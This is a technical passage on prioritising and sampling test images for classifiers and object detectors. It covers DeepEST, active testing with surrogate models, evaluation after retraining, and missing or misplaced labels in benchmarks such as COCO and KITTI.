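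Weights can correct for how images were selected only if every failing image had some chance of selection. A plain ranking gives images below the cut-off no chance, so no weights can correct for their omission.

Images with a very small chance of being selected can also distort the estimated failure rate. If an image with one-fiftieth of the average chance is a failure, it counts as 50 failures, which adds 25 percentage points to the estimate in a sample of 200. Guerriero and colleagues saw such spikes whenever a two-stage method, which picks a group of images and then an image within it, found an image that the model got wrong with high confidence.

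Simpler weighted sampling, which draws images in proportion to the classifier's lack of confidence, did better. With 200 labels per test, it found an average of 69.8 failures on the MNIST digits, compared with 14.6 for random sampling, and its accuracy estimates were about as good. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it found 143.6 failures compared with 78.0, but random sampling gave better accuracy estimates.

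DeepEST, which Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), looks for failures more aggressively. It makes 80% of its draws towards likely clusters of failures, based on the images already selected, and the rest at random. For a digit classifier with 99% accuracy, DeepEST found an average of 44.6 of the 95 failures in 200 draws, while random sampling found 1.9. According to the paper's abstract, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods, but for the least accurate classifier the ratio was only about 2.3.

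The accuracy estimates varied more. When DeepEST used confidence to choose images, its mean squared error for one CIFAR-10 classifier was about seven times that of random sampling. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data beat random sampling for three of the five classifiers. Random sampling can miss failures when they are rare. With a small budget, 18 of 30 random samples for the 99% accurate classifier contained no failures, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

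### Active testing

Those methods try to find failures and estimate accuracy at the same time. Active testing chooses which images to label only to make the estimate as precise as possible. Kossen and colleagues show that the ideal is to select each image with probability proportional to its loss. Dividing the loss by that probability would then give the same number for every image, so one label would be enough to calculate the average loss exactly.

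Nobody knows the loss before labelling, so active testing predicts it with a second model, called a surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate, for example a group of networks similar to the model under test.
2. For each unlabelled image, use the surrogate's predictions to estimate the loss. If the aim is to measure accuracy, this is the surrogate's probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. Draw an image with a probability proportional to that estimate, and label it.
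4. Weight its loss to correct for the uneven selection, and repeat. The surrogate can also learn from the new label.

With M labels from a pool of N images, the weight of the m-th image is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is its probability of selection from the images that remain. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses. With 100 labels from 1,000 images, the first image has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely as average to be selected, and 4.6 if it was one-fifth as likely. A minimum probability for every image prevents extreme weights.

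The model's own uncertainty works poorly in place of a surrogate because it is low when the model is confidently wrong. In one experiment with clothing images, selecting by the model's own entropy gave worse estimates than random selection. A random forest, which needs much less computation, gave the best estimates because its mistakes differed from the model's. Active testing with groups of networks as surrogates needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

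These experiments did not include detectors. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same correction for language models. The correction would transfer easily to an average over images, such as the share of images with a missed pedestrian. mAP is harder to correct because it depends on a single ranking of the detections from all images. An evaluator could give every detection and object the weight of its image when calculating precision and recall, but the resulting mAP would be only approximately unbiased.

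### After retraining

Labels collected to evaluate a detector can later help to improve it through retraining. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) recommends this because it helps to justify the cost of labelling. But the team cannot then use the same images to test whether the retraining worked. If the detector in the first example merely memorised the 64 failures that the team found, its failure rate on the pool would fall from 10% to 3.6% with no improvement on new images.

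Keeping some of the old detector's failures out of the training data prevents the new detector from memorising them, but testing only on those failures still favours the new detector. Suppose each detector fails on 100 of 1,000 images, and 70 of these are the same. The new detector fails on only 70% of the old one's failures, which looks like a large improvement, but the test leaves out the 30 images on which only the new detector fails. The controlled comparison between random and selected training images is less vulnerable to this bias, because it compares two retrained detectors and the test favours both.

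A team therefore needs labels for fresh images, including some that the old detector got right. It can choose these images at random or with the weighted methods above. Familiar benchmarks may also overstate accuracy. Guerriero and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on previously unseen images was lower than claimed, by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet.

### When the labels are wrong

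All of these corrections assume that the labels are right. If annotators overlooked a cyclist, a detector that finds the cyclist gets a false detection, and a ranking gets credit for putting that detection near the top. Suppose a detector returns ten detections, of which two are real errors and one is a correct detection of an unlabelled cyclist. APFD, the score for finding faults early, would be as follows for two rankings:

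| Ranking | Positions of real errors | Position of cyclist | APFD with correct labels | APFD with cyclist unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Ranking A is better at finding real errors, but the missing label makes B look better.

Such omissions are common in the standard benchmarks. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel four datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). Some annotators marked every possible object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. The errors below are percentages of the original number of labels. The stricter count includes only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and have an estimated probability of at least 80% of belonging to the class.

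| Dataset | Change in number of objects | Missing boxes | Missing boxes, stricter | Misplaced boxes | Misplaced boxes, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | +40.0% | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| KITTI | +60.0% | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | +8.6% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

Wrong class labels were much rarer, at no more than 2.6%. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets, but this depends on counting small or doubtful objects. In the stricter count, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

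The size of the problem also depends on the labelling rules. In KITTI, the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled in "don't care" regions, and the new labels include these objects. For COCO, the 40% increase in labelled objects implies that at least 29% of the objects in the new set had no label before, but a separate check by experts put the share of missing objects at 13.1%. Different treatment of groups, such as shelves of books, might explain the gap.

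More complete labels can move a detector's score in either direction. Some false detections become correct, but objects that nobody had labelled can become missed objects. These are the mAP scores for five detectors, using only objects whose new class label had a probability of at least 80%:

| Detector | COCO, original labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
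| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the order of the detectors as largely stable, which is fair for COCO, but Grounding DINO rises from fourth to first on KITTI. The three detectors that lost the most on KITTI had trained on its original labels, so they had probably learned to ignore the objects its annotators left out.

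*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study of KITTI by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, covered only pedestrians. Excluding very small objects and those in "don't care" regions, it found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes in 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels. The share of pedestrians with a missing or inaccurate label ranged from 18% to 49%, depending on which objects were counted. Asking annotators only whether an object was a pedestrian introduced several hundred new errors, so careless correction can make the labels worse.

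### Ranking suspected label errors

Finding these errors is itself a prioritisation problem, because people cannot recheck every image. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses a trained detector to score each image's labels, so that reviewers see the most doubtful images first. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, 2024) looks for labels that give the detector an unusually high loss. Its experiments used four kinds of simulated error: missing boxes, wrong classes, shifted boxes and boxes around background.

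Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network on labels they had deliberately damaged. They also released 459 real label errors from Cityscapes.

Real errors are harder to find than simulated ones. In the 2026 benchmark, Penquitt and colleagues compared ObjectLab, loss inspection and a third method, MetaDetect, with a simple method that ranks all the detections counted as false by confidence. The simple method came first on all four datasets. On COCO its average precision was 38.2, against 26.4 for the next best. At its best cut-off, 38% of the detections it flagged were real label errors, and it found 51% of all the errors.

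When prioritisation methods are tested, some of the confident failures that an uncertainty ranking seems to miss will be correct detections with faulty labels. A method designed to find confident failures may then get credit for finding these label errors.

A detector trained on faulty labels may also repeat their omissions. In the pedestrian study, one detector found only 186 of 330 missing or badly placed labels, no matter how low the confidence threshold was set. With looser rules about which objects counted, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

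*Datactive* (Yin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which all four developers of DeepView co-wrote, therefore avoids using the predictions of a detector trained on the faulty data. It makes two versions of the dataset, one with only the labelled objects and one that includes the background, and trains classifiers on both. It combines their predictions into a suspiciousness score for each labelled object and each image background. A high score for an object suggests a faulty annotation, such as a misplaced box, and a high score for a background suggests that it contains an unlabelled object.

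The researchers compared Datactive with six other methods on three datasets and report that it was effective. They also looked for naturally occurring faults, which is a harder test because other methods did poorly on real errors in 2026.

### What counts as a fault

Even with perfect labels, the best ranking depends on what the tester counts. A fault could be an image with at least one error, a single wrong detection, or a distinct cause that produces many errors. Suppose three methods each select three street photographs:

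- Method A selects two crowded photographs in which the detector labels 6 and 5 lorries as buses, and one that it handles correctly.
- Method B selects three photographs, each with one lorry labelled as a bus.
- Method C selects a photograph with a box misplaced because of glare and a false detection in a shop window, a second in which fog makes a van look like a car, and a third that the detector handles correctly.

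| Method | Failing images | Failing detections | Distinct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The detector makes the most errors on the photographs method A selects, but someone planning to retrain it might learn more from those method C selects.

Counting failing images also favours crowded scenes. If a detector handles each object correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it fails on 5% of photographs with one object and 64% of those with 20. A method could then score well just by selecting photographs with many objects. One missing label also makes a correctly handled photograph count as a failure, and this is more likely in a crowded scene.

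Distinct causes are closest to what a developer wants to repair, but they are the hardest to count because somebody has to decide which errors belong together. A lorry labelled as a bus at night could have a new cause or the same cause as an earlier error. The DeepEST experiments counted only failing images. Since the method searches for clusters of failures, its 44.6 failures on the digit classifier might have far fewer distinct causes.
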